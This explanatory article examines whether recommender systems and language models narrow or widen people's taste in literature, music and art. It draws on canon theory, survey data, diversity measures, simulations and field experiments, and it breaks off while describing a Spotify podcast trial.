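# AI systems as gatekeepers of literature, music and art

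## What cultural gatekeepers do and which tasks AI now performs

A cultural gatekeeper is a person, institution or system that decides which works of literature, music or art reach an audience and how they are presented. Publishers, editors, critics, booksellers, librarians, teachers and prize juries have long filled this role. Since the 1990s they have shared it with recommender systems, which pick or rank items for a user, usually from records of what people have chosen before. More recently, language models, which are AI systems trained on text to predict and produce language, have also taken on the role. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people can ask them for a reading list or the meaning of a poem.

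Researchers disagree about whether this change narrows what people read and hear, and whether it favours some traditions and ways of reading over others. The answers depend largely on which of the gatekeeper's tasks the software takes over and how researchers measure variety.

### Selecting, ranking and interpreting

Sociologists borrowed the word "gatekeeping" from research on how newsrooms choose stories. *Cultural Mediators and Gatekeepers* (Janssen and Verboord, 2015), a review of the field, uses the word only for the decision to admit or reject a work, and lists editing, selling, distributing and evaluating as separate jobs. A wider sense is more useful for comparing people with software, because a work can be admitted and still go unnoticed.

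The Dutch literary scholar Kees van Rees gave such a wider account in 1983. According to Janssen and Verboord, he argued that reviewers, essayists and academic critics together largely settle which texts count as legitimate fiction, how those texts rank, and which statements about them count as proper and relevant. Gatekeepers thus select, rank and interpret works. A prize jury does all three in a single season when it draws up a shortlist, picks a winner and publishes its reasons.

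Selection matters because the culture industries produce far more than audiences can take in. Hirsch (1972), in *Processing Fads and Fashions*, drew on trade papers and 53 interviews in publishing, recording and broadcasting to describe how firms cope with demand they cannot predict. They employ talent scouts to deal with artists and promoters to deal with the press. They release many titles, knowing that most will fail, and spend the promotion budget on a few. They also court the mass media, since a radio station that plays a record gives it publicity that the label cannot easily buy. But a station that does too many favours loses its listeners' trust. Hirsch's later essay, *Cultural Industries Revisited*, still treated gatekeepers and distributors as the critical link between creators and audiences.

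Critics do much of the ranking, although no procedure can prove a verdict on a novel true or false. According to Janssen and Verboord, critics cope by considering the reputation of the publisher or gallery, earlier reviews of the same artist, what rival outlets cover, and genre. A critic must also dissent now and then to make a name, but only within bounds that colleagues will accept. Human ranking already relies on other people's past choices, so software that ranks by past choices differs from it less than one might think. The effect of reviews varies by product. Favourable reviews help art-house films at the box office, while for blockbusters the amount of coverage matters more than the verdict.

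Reviews of the Barbadian novelist George Lamming illustrate how gatekeepers interpret works. In 1987, the sociologist Wendy Griswold compared American, British and West Indian reviews of his novels. American reviewers emphasized race, while British reviewers almost ignored it and wrote about his language and literary qualities, so readers in the two countries got quite different descriptions of the same novels.

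### How canons form

A canon is the set of works that a culture's institutions keep teaching, reprinting and citing. The critic Richard Ohmann, quoted in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models* (Toro Isaza and Kopp, 2025), defined it as a "shared understanding of what literature is worth preserving".

In rough outline, a publisher's good name helps its books win reviews. Some reviewed books attract essays and academic criticism, and a few of those enter textbooks, from which, as Janssen and Verboord point out, students learn both whom to read and what kinds of things to say. Teachers' orders then keep those titles in print, so they are still available to the next generation of teachers. Once established, such choices are hard to reverse. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) similarly describes schools and journals as institutions that filter, amplify and authorize some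 variants of a culture over others.

In *The Rules of Art*, first published in 1992, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that critics, dealers and publishers help to produce the value of a work, which he equated with belief in its value. They can do so because they hold symbolic capital, the prestige that makes others accept their judgement. Every reviewer therefore claims both that the work deserves discussion and that they have the right to discuss it. Bourdieu used the religious word "consecration" for the step that sets a few works apart from the rest.

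In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the American literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith made a related philosophical argument that a work has value for a community because it does something that the community's needs and circumstances call for. On this view, value is neither a fixed property of the text nor mere whim. Works that do well early get copied, quoted and anthologized, and they then help form the tastes by which later readers judge them and other works. This process is a feedback loop, which Smith described decades before anyone applied that term to streaming services.

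John Guillory's *Cultural Capital* (1993) shifted attention from the list of canonical works to the classroom. It pointed out that nobody encounters the canon as a whole, and that students encounter only the part on their syllabus. Schools use the syllabus to teach a prestigious way of reading and speaking, and students get unequal access to it. On this view, adding an author to the list does little for people who never take the classes. Guillory's argument also applies to software, because it holds that access and the way people read matter as much as which titles are on offer.

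In *What Is World Literature?* (2003), David Damrosch defined world literature as works that circulate beyond the language and culture in which they began. Under this definition, a masterpiece that no one translates or reviews abroad does not qualify. Janssen and Verboord report that foreign coverage in European and US elite newspapers grew more diverse between 1955 and 2005 but stayed largely confined to a select group of countries.

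Harold Bloom rejected most of this. In *The Western Canon* (1994), a study of 26 writers, he argued that works enter the canon through aesthetic strength: originality, command of figurative language and power of thought. In his account, later writers choose the canon by struggling with predecessors whose influence they cannot escape. He called feminist and postcolonial critics "resenters" who reshape the canon for political ends, a charge that Toro Isaza and Kopp report and dispute.

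Some historical evidence supports each side. Sully Prudhomme won the first Nobel Prize in Literature in 1901, but few people now read his poems, so official honours do not guarantee survival. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly and was revived decades after its author's death, which suggests that merit wins out, but the revival came through the efforts of critics, biographers and publishers. The two sides disagree about whether a strong work would last without such help, and nobody can rerun literary history to test this. Gatekeepers matter on either view, because even a reader with Bloom's confidence in merit can recognize it only in books that reach them.

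### How recommender systems and language models work

The European Commission's *New study recommends improvements for the discoverability of European cultural content online* (April 2026) described platforms, algorithms and recommender systems as playing "a gatekeeper role" in music and books. The description fits, but recommender systems and language models perform different gatekeeping tasks and use different evidence.

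The classic recommendation method is collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar histories have chosen. Suppose Ana has played Nina Simone and Fela Kuti, and Ben has played both of them and Miriam Makeba. Because their histories overlap, the software recommends Makeba to Ana. With millions of users, a common version gives each listener and each song a short list of numbers. The software scores a pairing by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. It adjusts all the numbers until the scores match the plays on record. It can then score songs the listener has never heard and put the highest-scoring ones at the top of the screen.

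This procedure uses no information about what a song sounds like or what a novel is about. A new work has no history and therefore no useful score, which engineers call the cold-start problem. A hit has plenty of history, which can lead to popularity bias, where the system recommends already popular works more often than users' preferences warrant. Commercial services reduce these effects by adding other signals, such as audio features, text descriptions and editors' choices.

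Collaborative filtering thus selects and ranks works but does almost no interpretation. It usually selects from a catalogue that people have assembled, but the catalogue can be so large that this second selection determines nearly everything users see. Gracenote's *TV search and discovery in the AI era* (2026) counts more than 1.8 million programme titles across nearly 350 subscription video catalogues, while a television screen shows only a few rows of titles. Other software can hide a work altogether. *Before ChatGPT, there was Rekognition*, a critical essay in the Australian literary magazine Overland, says that Amazon's classification and moderation algorithms can determine whether and where books appear in its shop.

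Developers train a language model to predict the next word or fragment of a word across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give answers that people find helpful. When someone asks it for a great novel, it produces a title that this training has made a probable response. Toro Isaza and Kopp suggest that models build their own literary canons by attaching high probabilities to particular authors and titles. A model can recommend a novel without having processed it, because encyclopedia entries, reviews and forum posts that mention the novel can be enough.

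Collaborative filtering draws on people's behavior, such as purchases, while a language model draws on what people wrote, so the two can favor different works. A romance series with millions of buyers but few essays about it should do better under collaborative filtering, and a difficult modernist novel with a large scholarly literature should do better with a language model. The difference is smaller as of 2026 because many chatbots search the web or query a database before they answer, so the titles they suggest depend partly on someone else's ranking.

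Language models perform all of the gatekeeper's tasks. They name a few works, rank them and explain them. In an example from Gracenote, a conventional recommendation screen shows a viewer who has finished the television comedy *Nobody Wants This* a row of other popular sitcoms. In Gracenote's sample of a language model's answer, each suggestion comes with a reason. *Fleabag*, for instance, is suggested as a sharp romantic comedy-drama. A model can also rewrite a film's description for each viewer. Two people who ask a chatbot about the same film may get different accounts of it, whereas a newspaper critic publishes one review for everyone.

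Such systems are already in ordinary products. Amazon uses its own language model in Fire TV search, and Google has built Gemini into Android TV. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, mentions a BBC Sounds trial of AI for personalized audio streams. People still do most of the work of acquiring manuscripts, setting syllabuses and awarding prizes, though some publishers, libraries and schools have begun to use AI in these tasks.

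### How many people use AI to find or understand works

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter did so daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In the UK, Ofcom found that 54% of adults reported using AI tools, up from 31% in 2024. These figures cover general use and don't show how many people were looking for a novel or a record.

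The best figure for books comes from BookNet Canada's *Canadian Book Consumer Study 2025*, in which 3% of book buyers learned of the book they bought from an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude, as did 0% of library borrowers. Among buyers, 22% learned of the book through recommendations and reviews, and 19% by browsing or searching, online or in person. BookNet Canada surveyed 1,979 English-speaking adults in July and December 2025. It had never asked about AI before, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

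US evidence points the same way but is weaker. In June 2026 CBS News (2026) asked 2,023 adults where they go for book recommendations and allowed several answers. Of these, 40% named friends and family, 28% reviews, 20% social media and 9% book clubs, while 45% said they decide on their own. The pollsters did not offer AI as an answer. Scribd's *The 2026 State of Reading Report* (2025) put personal acquaintances ahead of every other source, including AI tools, among people who had paid for e-book or audiobook subscriptions, but Scribd's announcement gave no percentage for AI. The result also suits Scribd's business, because the company runs a service built around book clubs.

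These figures cover only people who knowingly asked an AI tool, so they leave out much of what recommender systems do. Someone who finds a novel in an online shop or a social media feed has usually found it in a list that software put in order. CBS News found that 40% of Americans under 30 take book recommendations from social media or influencers. The 3% is a fair estimate of chatbots' direct share of book discovery in one country in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the role of algorithms as a whole.

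In music, automated selection is far more common, although the surveys do not measure it separately. DIMA (2026), the trade body for US streaming services, reports that 78% use streaming to find new releases and 88% of streamers use it to discover older songs. The research firm MusicWatch surveyed 3,555 people aged 13 to 70 for DIMA. The figures include both people who search for a song by title and people who let an algorithm choose. *Music Discovery*, an undated analysis by the consultancy Bain & Company, comes closer to measuring automated selection. It reports that most US listeners, across age groups, find new songs through playlists that streaming services create, though staff as well as software make these playlists.

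Gracenote found that 52% of US consumers think chatbots could become their favourite source of entertainment information. StreamTV Insider's *Rise in AI chatbot use may signal shifts for CTV content search* reports from the same research that 49% of 13- and 14-year-olds named chatbots the best source of film and TV recommendations, against 41% for the menus and guides of streaming and cable services. These figures should be read with caution because Gracenote sells the data that such chatbots need, and because the sample consisted of more than 4,000 internet and chatbot users (PPC Land, 2026), so the shares do not apply to the whole population. Ofcom figures from July 2026 suggest that many British viewers still start with a streaming service or broadcaster, as 26% turn first to Netflix when they think about what to watch and 25% to the BBC.

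There is hardly any data on how many people use AI to understand a work, but news offers a rough comparison. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets used chatbots for news each week. Of those users, 42% asked follow-up questions, 34% wanted summaries and 30% wanted the news made easier to follow. These users evidently want explanation as well as headlines. Students and readers may well use chatbots the same way for novels, but the surveys of book buyers don't measure this.

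### Individual and aggregate diversity

"Narrowing" can refer to one person or to a whole population. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Aggregate diversity is how evenly the population's consumption is spread over the available works. One can rise while the other falls.

A common measure for both is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Let *p* be the share of plays that goes to a given song. For each song, multiply *p* by its natural logarithm, then add up the results and change the sign:

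H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If all plays go to one song, H is 0. If they fall equally on *n* songs, H is ln *n*.

If four listeners each play only one song, and each plays a different one (A, B, C or D), every listener's entropy is 0. The population's plays are split equally among four songs, so its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose a recommender then leads all four listeners to play A and B equally, so that nobody plays C or D. Each listener's entropy rises to ln 2, or 0.69, because they now play two songs instead of one. The population's entropy falls to 0.69 because its plays are now split between two songs instead of four.

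When all listeners play music equally often, population entropy equals average individual entropy plus a term that measures how much listeners differ from one another. That term falls from 1.39 to 0 because all four people now play exactly the same music. This loss of difference between people's choices is homogenization in the strict sense.

This outcome is not mathematically inevitable. The recommender could have let each listener keep the original song and add a neighbour's, so that the first played A and B, the second B and C, the third C and D, and the fourth D and A.

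| Situation | Entropy of each listener | Entropy of the population | Difference between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plays one song of their own | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| All play A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each adds a neighbour's song | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Individual variety rises just as much in the last case, and every song keeps its audience, though the listeners have still grown more alike.

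Researchers also use other measures, such as the number of distinct works that anyone chooses, the share of plays that goes to the biggest hits, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs get equal plays and approaches 1 when one song out of many gets all the plays. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.5 if all four songs are counted. If only songs with at least one play are counted, it stays at 0, because A and B have equal plays and C and D are left out. Entropy also has a limitation, which is that it ignores how similar the songs are. Two waltzes by the same composer have the same entropy as a waltz and a raga if the plays are split the same way.

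## Arguments and simulations: how AI could narrow or widen taste

In 2006 the journalist Chris Anderson argued in *The Long Tail* that online recommendations lead people from familiar hits to niche works they don't know. Others suspected that recommendations mostly promote the hits. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, tried to reconcile the two views with a small mathematical model and a larger simulation. They kept the catalogue fixed and looked only at the recommender's effect on sales.

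### Recommenders that learn from sales

In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, customers arrive one at a time and each buys one of two products, white or black. Without advice, a customer buys white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability *r*. Fleder and Hosanagar describe this as drawing balls from two urns. The first urn holds the customers' tastes and never changes. The second holds the sales record, which starts with one ball of each colour and gains a ball of the colour sold after every purchase.

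The next customer buys white with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* while white is ahead, and *p*(1 − *r*) while it is behind. If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.35, and white's share of sales eventually settles at one of them. White ends up with 85% of sales in about 73% of runs. In the other 27%, black ends up with 65%, although only 30% of customers would have chosen it unaided. The average gap between white's share and an even split grows from 20 percentage points when customers choose unaided to about 30.

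Other values give different outcomes. When customers strongly prefer one product and pay little attention to the recommender, it adds slightly to that product's lead. When they are nearly indifferent and usually follow its advice, early luck decides which product dominates. Sales can also become more even. With *p* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.25, white's share can settle at 70% or at 45%, which is closer to an even split than the original 60%.

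The simulation used 50 customers and 50 products on a map, where a short distance meant a good match. At the start, customers knew many of the mainstream products in the middle of the map and a few near their own position. A recommendation made the customer permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that one occasion. Fleder and Hosanagar tested two collaborative filters. The basic one recommended whatever had sold best among similar customers. The other also gave a lower ranking to products that sold well everywhere, on the assumption that customers already knew about them. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

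| | Gini coefficient of sales | Products each customer knew | Different products each customer bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| Basic filter | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| Filter that marks down hits | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |

Both filters made sales more concentrated because neither could recommend a product that similar customers had never bought, even if it would have suited someone well. The best-known conclusion from this work is that people discover new products, but the same ones as each other. For purchases, this is true only of the filter that ranks popular products lower. With the basic filter, customers heard of more products but bought fewer different ones.

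The writer Tom Slee used the model to explain why Netflix subscribers might sincerely report broader viewing while overall diversity falls. In runs quoted in Crooked Timber's *Tom Slee on monopoly populism and cultural niches*, customers with a recommender tried an average of 3.5 products over 75 choices, compared with 2.4 without one. Slee chose these runs to make the point and acknowledged that other outcomes were possible.

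The results depend on several assumptions. When recommendations only informed customers and did not make a purchase more likely, the Gini coefficient rose by 1.4% with the basic filter and fell by 1.4% with the filter that marks down hits. Customers in the main simulation could also buy the same product repeatedly, which suits songs on a streaming service better than novels. When Fleder and Hosanagar ruled out repeat purchases, the basic filter still concentrated sales, but the other filter could spread them out.

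A list of the five best sellers produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than either filter did. A recommender could therefore make sales more even if it replaces a shop's best-seller list, but could make them less even if the shop had no such list. Fleder and Hosanagar also note that online shops stock more titles, which may offset the recommender's effect, and that people may enjoy seeing the same films as their friends. Field experiments have since tested some of these predictions on real customers.

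### Why language models may concentrate choices further

A language model can favour well-known works even without sales records. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, point out that training text overrepresents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies. A novel with thousands of reviews in English gives a model much more to learn from than an equally admired novel that critics have discussed mainly in Bengali.

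The way a model produces its answers can add to this imbalance. Suppose a model has learned to answer a request for a good novel with one of four titles, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how strongly the software favours likely answers. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities *q* add up to 1:

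*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives the third column below.

| Title | Learned probability (*T* = 1) | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 33% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 16% |

Title D loses two-thirds of its recommendations even though no one has judged it a worse book. The entropy of the answers falls from 1.28 to 1.08. As the temperature approaches zero, everyone who asks gets title A.

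The example is simplified, since a real model usually builds a title from several fragments and applies the temperature to each one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why raising the temperature or adjusting similar settings often fails to restore meaningful variety, and notes that attempts to increase variety can degrade the text.

Tuning a model on human preferences may narrow its answers before anyone sets a sampling temperature. Developers show raters pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour the answer that was more probable under the untuned model, even when both are equally correct. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, a tuned model gives the majority's preferred answer far more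 often than the majority's size warrants.

This effect can be large. If 60% of raters prefer title A to title B, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1. Under the standard formula, tuning raises those odds to the power 1/β, where β sets how strongly tuning keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a common value, and the model began with no preference, the odds become about 58 to 1. The model then recommends A about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B.

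Researchers disagree about how much tuning itself reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety but a later round of preference tuning reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the openly documented Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks, and found that the same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match. Training thus often narrows the range of answers, but developers have some control over this.

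The number of models in use also matters. If a second model ranks the four titles in the opposite order, and half of all readers use each model, the titles get about 28, 22, 22 and 28% of recommendations at a temperature of 0.5. Each model gives narrow answers, but together they recommend all four titles almost equally often. That benefit disappears if everyone uses the same model, or if different companies' models have learned the same ranking.

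In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) warn that systems which share data or underlying models may keep giving the same people the same bad outcome. If one such system overlooks an author, all the others could too.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) offers evidence that different models give similar answers. It collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that description, based on an analysis that found one dominant image and many less common ones. It also found that 20 to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still counted as similar by the original test, partly because they answered the same question. The critique leaves open whether the hivemind is real. Neither paper tested book recommendations,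 so they provide only indirect evidence about whether rival chatbots would suggest the same novels.

### The case that AI will narrow taste

Sourati and colleagues worry that people who write and think with the same few systems may take on the systems' common phrases and ideas, and that their writing then becomes material for training new models. Small, isolated groups can still develop variety because their members lead different lives, but a system that everyone shares may suppress differences before they develop. Sourati and colleagues add that models pull people towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthier populations rather than towards a neutral middle. Most of their evidence concerns writing and opinions, but their argument extends to reading if people also let models decide what is worth reading.

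Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) begin *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with the complaint that people increasingly enjoy the same songs, films and television shows. They use "monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, and show that it can do harm even when the algorithm is more accurate than any of the people it replaces.

Their example is two firms hiring staff, but the reasoning also fits two publishers who each want one manuscript from the same pile. Each can use its own editor's ranking or a slightly more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. They choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, whoever goes second gets the manuscript that the algorithm ranked second. If the second publisher uses its own editor instead, it gets an independent ranking. Under the model's assumptions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best manuscript,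 each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Each publisher still does better by using the algorithm, yet for some levels of accuracy both would do better if neither used it. The problem disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm acts in its own interest, the firms together obtain at least half of the best possible total value. This holds for any number of firms, provided that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A system that consistently placed translated novels below weaker novels in English would violate that condition, and the guarantee weakens as such bias grows.

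Both papers apply better to publishers than to readers, because the harm arises when one firm hires a candidate and the next no longer can, whereas any number of people can read the same novel. Both also assume that each candidate has a true value on which all firms agree. Bloom might have accepted something like this for literature, but Herrnstein Smith would not have, because she held that a work's value depends on a community's needs.

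*The Super-Canon Problem*, an essay on Substack, describes a loss that these models leave out. Its writer discovered the punk band the Ramones through *Greatest Hits Live*, a 1996 concert album that few critics would recommend to a beginner, and then found the band's celebrated studio records surprisingly tame. According to the essay, ChatGPT will always name *Rocket to Russia* as the best Ramones album. The writer agrees with that choice but worries that everyone will now come to the band by the same route. The essay argues that good new art often comes from odd combinations of older work, which need people who have heard different things in different orders.

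The essay does not test what ChatGPT recommends. It also blames older institutions, such as the review site Allmusic and university writing programmes, for part of the same trend. Its prediction is fairly hopeful, since the writer expects a stronger consensus to make audiences eager for eccentric voices.

### The case that AI will widen taste

A chatbot user can ask for the Ramones album that critics like least, or for Bengali novels from small presses, which the usual row of recommended titles doesn't allow. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of models' answers, which suggests that models can produce a wider range of answers than they give by default. But a reader has to know what to ask for. Sourati and colleagues also caution that when users ask for a particular group's perspective, models often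 return the group's average view or an outsider's stereotype of it.

Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI makes work within a field more alike but argues that the same process can connect distant fields. Specialists develop vocabularies that outsiders struggle to follow. When a model restates their knowledge in common terms, the knowledge loses some of its variety but becomes easier to combine with ideas from elsewhere. An admirer of Icelandic sagas might ask a model for Japanese war tales told with similar restraint. Collaborative filtering would make that connection only if enough people had already chosen both.

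Ghafouri argues that people who question and recombine AI's answers may increase variety, while people who accept them will reduce it. Acceptance may be more common, in Ghafouri's view, because taking a fluent answer requires much less effort than searching. The argument is theoretical, and Ghafouri doesn't estimate how many people do each.

AI may also develop preferences unlike those of human critics. *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* describes an informal test, done when GPT-4.5 was new, in which a specialized version of ChatGPT rated poems. It scored a poem by Emily Dickinson at 95 out of 100, one by A. E. Housman at 89 and one by William McGonagall at 61, which the essay considers largely right. It then rated an AI-generated imitation of *Paradise Lost* as highly as the Dickinson. The essay finds this verdict baffling but speculates that such tastes, combined with fan fiction, might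 lead to a new kind of literature. Newer models have since replaced the one tested. An AI critic that overrates machine-made verse could just as easily crowd out other work.

Human gatekeepers also narrow the choice, through best-seller lists and through newspapers whose foreign arts coverage centres on a few countries. A fair test therefore compares AI with the critics, shops and lists it replaces. But human gatekeepers disagree, as American and British reviewers did about George Lamming. A chatbot could be no narrower than a typical critic and still reduce variety if it replaced hundreds of critics who recommended different books.

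### A simulation of newer recommenders

Generative recommenders, a recent type of recommender system, borrow methods from language models. They give each product a short series of codes, like a library shelf mark that narrows from a broad subject to a single book, and recommend a product by predicting its codes one at a time. Older systems give each product a single identifier and score the products directly.

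Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, using a simulation called RecLoop. They used Amazon review data to create about 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. A language model, Qwen3-8B, played each shopper from a profile based on a real customer's history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed each shopper five products, the shopper picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on all the picks.

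The range of product categories on the shoppers' lists generally narrowed, but usually more slowly with the two generative systems, TIGER and OneRec, than with the older SASRec and Mamba4Rec. In one case, OneRec's lists of toys stayed more varied than at the start. The table shows two other measures. Overlap is the number of products that two shoppers' lists share, divided by the number of different products on the two lists combined, averaged over all pairs of shoppers. The Gini coefficient here measures how unevenly the system displayed the products, not how unevenly they sold.

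| System | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Older | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Older | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

For office products, the generative systems kept shoppers' lists more distinct. The results for toys are mixed, because OneRec finished with the most overlap between shoppers' lists of the four systems. Both generative systems also showed toys more unevenly than the older ones at the start and the end, although their Gini coefficients rose less. For office products, all four systems finished with Gini coefficients between 0.966 and 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. The simulation supports the claim that generative systems are slower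 to narrow what individuals see, but it doesn't show that they give neglected products a better chance.

The codes help explain the pattern. In TIGER's recommendations of office products, the share of the ten most common first codes rose from 27% at the start to nearly 87% at the end. The system used fewer and fewer broad groups of products, though it kept some variety within each. TIGER lost more variety when the researchers built the codes from purchase histories instead of product descriptions, which fits Fleder and Hosanagar's explanation. But for toys, OneRec sometimes kept more variety with codes built from purchases.

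Yang and colleagues did not check their simulated shoppers against real ones, and they ran each setup only once. They therefore present the results as a comparison between systems, not as an estimate of how much narrowing happens in real life. One language model made all the shoppers' choices at a temperature of zero, so any tendency it has towards typical products could have distorted the results by making the shoppers more alike.

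Unlike these shoppers, readers can also reject all five suggestions, borrow a friend's copy or give up on a novel after thirty pages. A book can change what its reader wants next in ways that a profile of past purchases may not predict, and some people avoid a title because everyone else is reading it. Simulations of local music have similar limits as substitutes for real listeners. RecLoop's shoppers also could not talk to the recommender, so the simulation cannot test the argument that conversation helps people find obscure works.

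## Field experiments with recommender systems

Simulated shoppers behave as their designers specify, so researchers have also run experiments on real people. In a randomized field experiment, researchers randomly assign which users see recommendations, or which version they see. If the groups are large, a clear difference in what they choose can be attributed to the recommendations.

### The Music Lab experiment

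*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on how hits arise, which used download counts instead of a recommender system. Visitors to a website called Music Lab could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers and young adults.

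A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The software assigned the rest at random to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar audiences but separate histories, so the researchers could rerun history on a small scale, which nobody can do with the history of literature.

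The experiment had two versions. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column, ranked by downloads. In both versions, downloads were more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, in all eight worlds than among the visitors who saw no download counts. The ranked version produced more inequality than the grid.

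Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by the average gap, in percentage points, between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. This gap was larger between the worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts.

The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This partly supports both sides of the dispute over how canons form, since appeal limited how well or badly a song could do and early luck decided much of the rest. But "quality" here means only what young internet users liked when they chose alone, which is not what Harold Bloom meant by aesthetic strength.

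The comparison between the grid and the chart is weaker than the comparisons within each version, because the chart changed the position of the songs as well as the prominence of the counts, and 74% of its visitors were female, compared with 36% for the grid. People also put little effort into choosing, since the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. Salganik and colleagues nevertheless expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media add to it.

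*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. In the same way, a recommender that overrates a song could increase its sales, which would then make the rating seem correct.

### Two large trials with opposite results

Kartik Hosanagar, who helped develop the two-urn model, later tested its prediction on real customers. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports the results. The trial ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers, and covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. About 77% of visitors saw no recommendations. The others saw a panel of about six more products on each product's page. For one group, the panel showed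 products that people who viewed the item had also viewed. For another, it showed products that people who bought the item had also bought. Both methods are forms of collaborative filtering.

Both panels concentrated sales, the purchase-based one more strongly. With that panel, the top subcategory (a group such as speakers or comedy films) rose from 2.2% to 5.6% of purchases, and the top five rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. In the department for films, music and books, the Gini coefficient for purchases rose from 0.85 to 0.90 with the purchase-based panel but hardly changed with the view-based one.

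The shop had 16 departments. When Lee and Hosanagar compared purchases by subcategory, the increase in concentration was statistically significant in seven departments with the purchase-based panel and in four with the view-based one. When they compared individual products, it was significant in all 16.

Individual diversity showed no such pattern. It rose in some departments and fell in others, but mostly did not change measurably. Films are the clearest example of overall sales becoming more concentrated while individual customers bought more widely. Without recommendations, action was the best-selling genre. With the purchase-based panel, it was comedy, whose share of sales was 11 percentage points larger than action's had been. Customers with the panel also bought across more genres, but they branched out into the same ones, much as the earlier simulation's best-known conclusion had suggested.

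The results for individual visitors rest on little data. Only 16,774 visitors, or 1.5%, bought anything during the two weeks, and most of them bought a single item, which can't show how varied a person's taste is. Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products sold more in absolute terms while losing market share. But purchases per visitor rose by only about 5% with the purchase-based panel, so it is unlikely that niche products did both.

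A trial at Spotify had the opposite result. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, all of them saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. For the other group, a neural network chose the ten podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details.

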